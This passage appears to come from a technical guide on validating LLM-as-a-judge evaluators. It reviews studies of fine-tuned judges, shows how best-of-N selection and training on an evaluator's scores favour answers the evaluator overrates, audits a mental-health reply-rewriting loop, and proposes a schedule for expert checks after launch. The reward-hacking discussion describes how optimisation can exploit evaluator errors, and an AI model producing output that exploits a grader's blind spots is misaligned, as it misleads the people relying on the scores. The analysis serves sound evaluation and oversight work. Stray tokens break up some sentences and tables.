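Fine-tuning can make an evaluator better at one kind of scoring and worse at others. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested four fine-tuned judges on each other's test sets. Each judge did well on its own test set. Prometheus, trained to give scores, reached a correlation of 0.864 on its own test, against 0.742 for GPT-4. JudgeLM, trained to compare two answers, reached only 0.398 on the same test.

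The judges also relied heavily on style. When the worse answer was better presented, they chose the right answer only 17% to 47% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 was right 64% to 77% of the time. When Huang and colleagues asked two of the judges to assess a specific quality, such as factual accuracy, the results were about the same as with the general prompt, which suggests that the judges largely ignored the new instructions.

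All four judges came from early models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence of how a current fine-tuned evaluator would compare with a current general one. Later evidence is mixed. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained newer models to pick the correct answer from a pair. On maths problems, every judge trained on answers from weaker models was less accurate on answers from stronger ones. Retraining on the stronger models' answers consistently helped, so unfamiliarity must have been part of the cause, though stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. Judges were also less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training.

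By contrast, REAL, the 2026 training method described earlier, improved correlation only on benchmarks that differed from its training data. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily limit an evaluator to material like its training data, but a team can't tell whether it has from good results on familiar data. A team can test this by leaving one answering system and one topic out of the training data, then comparing the evaluator's error on them with its error on familiar material.

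Yan and colleagues tested Public-Evaluator on unfamiliar material by having it score 100 answers to medical exam questions from MedQA. They wanted to know whether an evaluator trained for public health would mark down sound clinical reasoning. They compared its scores with those GPT-5 gave when following standard clinical guidelines.

| Dimension | Public-Evaluator's mean | GPT-5's mean | Correlation |
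|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 8.12 | 8.18 | 0.83 |
| Terminology | 7.65 | 8.15 | 0.78 |

The similar means for reasoning suggest that Public-Evaluator isn't much harsher than GPT-5 on clinical answers, but they don't show that either evaluator's scores are right. GPT-5 wrote all the answers it scored, and it had helped settle disputed labels in Public-Evaluator's training data. If both evaluators overrate GPT-5's style, their scores will still agree.

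The correlation is also weak evidence of agreement with physicians. If GPT-5's reasoning scores correlated at 0.60 with physicians', Public-Evaluator's could correlate with physicians' at anywhere from 0.05 to 0.94, given the correlation of 0.83 between the two evaluators. The published results cover only two of the six dimensions and leave out accuracy. Physician scores for the same 100 answers, ideally with some answers from weaker models added, would have been much better evidence.

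### Answers selected for their scores

Developers often use an evaluator to improve answers as well as to score them. They may generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one, or train a model to write answers that score well. Both methods favour answers that the evaluator overrates, so the agreement with experts measured on ordinary answers may not hold for these.

Suppose the true scores of possible answers to a question and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the error happens to raise its score, and here the two contribute equally. Suppose also that, separately from these errors, 2% of answers contain a fault that the evaluator scores as a strength, such as a confident reference to a guideline that doesn't exist.

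| Answers to choose from | Real gain from choosing the top score | Extra gain that is only error | Chance that at least one answer has the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 8% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 28% |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 87% |

When the evaluator chooses the best of 16 answers, it overrates the winner by 1.25 points on average, although it has no bias on ordinary answers. Selection still helps, because the winner really is better than average. The fault is more dangerous because it would appear in only about two of 100 random test answers and hardly affect the MAE. But if the evaluator gives faulty answers the highest score, choosing the best of 100 would select a faulty one 87% of the time.

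Training a model on the evaluator's scores makes high-scoring features of its answers more common with each update, so a fault that was rare in the test set can become normal. Training can also produce new kinds of answer that the test set didn't contain.

Ordinary agreement figures are a poor guide even to how well an evaluator picks the best of several answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions put to chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Much of the overall correlation came from differences in answer quality between questions, which don't help in choosing among answers to one question. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection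 would have given.

Ties were part of the problem, since GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of pairs. In a separate test with two answers per question, asking it directly which answer was better raised the share of the possible improvement achieved by selection from 21% to 61%. A team that selects answers by score should measure this share on its own data, using expert scores as the reference.

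### A blind check on rewritten replies

TheraAgent, a system by Rahman and colleagues, uses TheraJudge to improve replies to people seeking mental health support. TheraJudge scores a reply, a second model lists the reply's problems and suggests changes, and a third rewrites it. The cycle repeats up to eight times, and the system keeps the version with the highest quality score. TheraJudge agreed strongly with human raters on replies that had not been optimised this way, so that agreement can't show whether the rewritten replies are better.

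The researchers therefore had a clinician rate 267 original replies and their final versions without knowing which was which. The average rating rose from 4.26 to 4.69 on the five-point scale, with the largest gain in helpfulness (3.89 to 4.62). A gain this large over 267 pairs is very unlikely to be chance, and the clinician's scores played no part in the rewriting, so the result is good evidence that following TheraJudge's scores didn't just exploit its errors.

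Only one clinician rated both versions, so the gain may partly reflect that person's taste. The researchers also chose cases where the original replies were weak, and ordinary replies would leave less room for improvement. They report that ratings of 3 or below rose by 2.45 points on average, but some of that rise would happen without any real improvement, because unusually low ratings are often partly due to chance.

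Two more clinicians rated the final versions, and in 96% of cases all three clinicians agreed on whether the reply scored at least 3. Nearly all replies probably did, and if each clinician independently gave 98% of replies a 3 or more, all three would agree 94% of the time by chance. Rahman and colleagues also report that at least two of the three agreed in every case, which is always true with three raters and two categories.

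The safety figures contradict each other. In the table, the original replies average 4.95 for safety, but 10.1% of them score 3 or below, in which case the average could be at most 4.80. Raising a tenth of the replies by the reported 3.19 points would have increased the average by about 0.32, but the table shows an increase of 0.03. Either the safety gain was much larger than the table shows or far fewer replies were unsafe at the start.

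The most useful missing numbers are TheraJudge's own scores before and after rewriting. If its average rose by 0.5 points while the clinician's rose by 0.43, the evaluator would have measured the improvement well. If its average rose by 1.5, most of the apparent gain would have been error, and further rewriting might add little but more error. Any team that optimises against an evaluator should compare the evaluator's gain with the expert's.

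It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from TheraJudge. Removing it from the cycle reduced the gain by 0.21 points, but GPT-4o scored that comparison, not a clinician.

### Fresh expert scores after launch

Philipp and colleagues recommend checking evaluators against physicians' marks periodically, because results may change as providers update their models. The questions and answers will change too. The schedule below would suit a team whose evaluator decides which answers users see. Its numbers are a starting point and should rise with the harm a wrong score could do.

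| When | What experts score | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 300 answers to real users' questions, with extra very good and very bad ones | Error at each expert score and for each system |
| After the first month | 300 random answers that passed | Share that experts would have blocked |
| Every three months | 100 random answers and 50 near the pass mark | Bias and MAE against the launch figures |
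| When a new system, topic or language arrives | 200 answers from it | Bias against that of familiar material |
| After selecting or training on the evaluator's scores | 100 pairs of old and new answers, blind | The experts' gain against the evaluator's |
| When the evaluator or its prompt changes | Nothing new at first | New scores for old expert-scored answers |

The sample that experts review must include some answers the evaluator passed. If experts see only blocked answers or users' complaints, they will find cases where the evaluator is too strict but miss most of those where it is dangerously lenient. If they find no harmful answers among 100 that passed, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. Finding none among 300 would lower that limit to about 1%.

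The team should also calculate the overall error from the random answers alone, because the extra answers near the pass mark aren't typical. If the signed errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference in bias between two batches of 100 answers has a standard error of 0.21 points. The quarterly check would then usually detect a shift of 0.6 points but often miss one of 0.3. Combining several quarters makes a slow drift easier to see.

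The new scores can also help repair the evaluator, through recalibration or further training, provided the team sets some aside to test the result.
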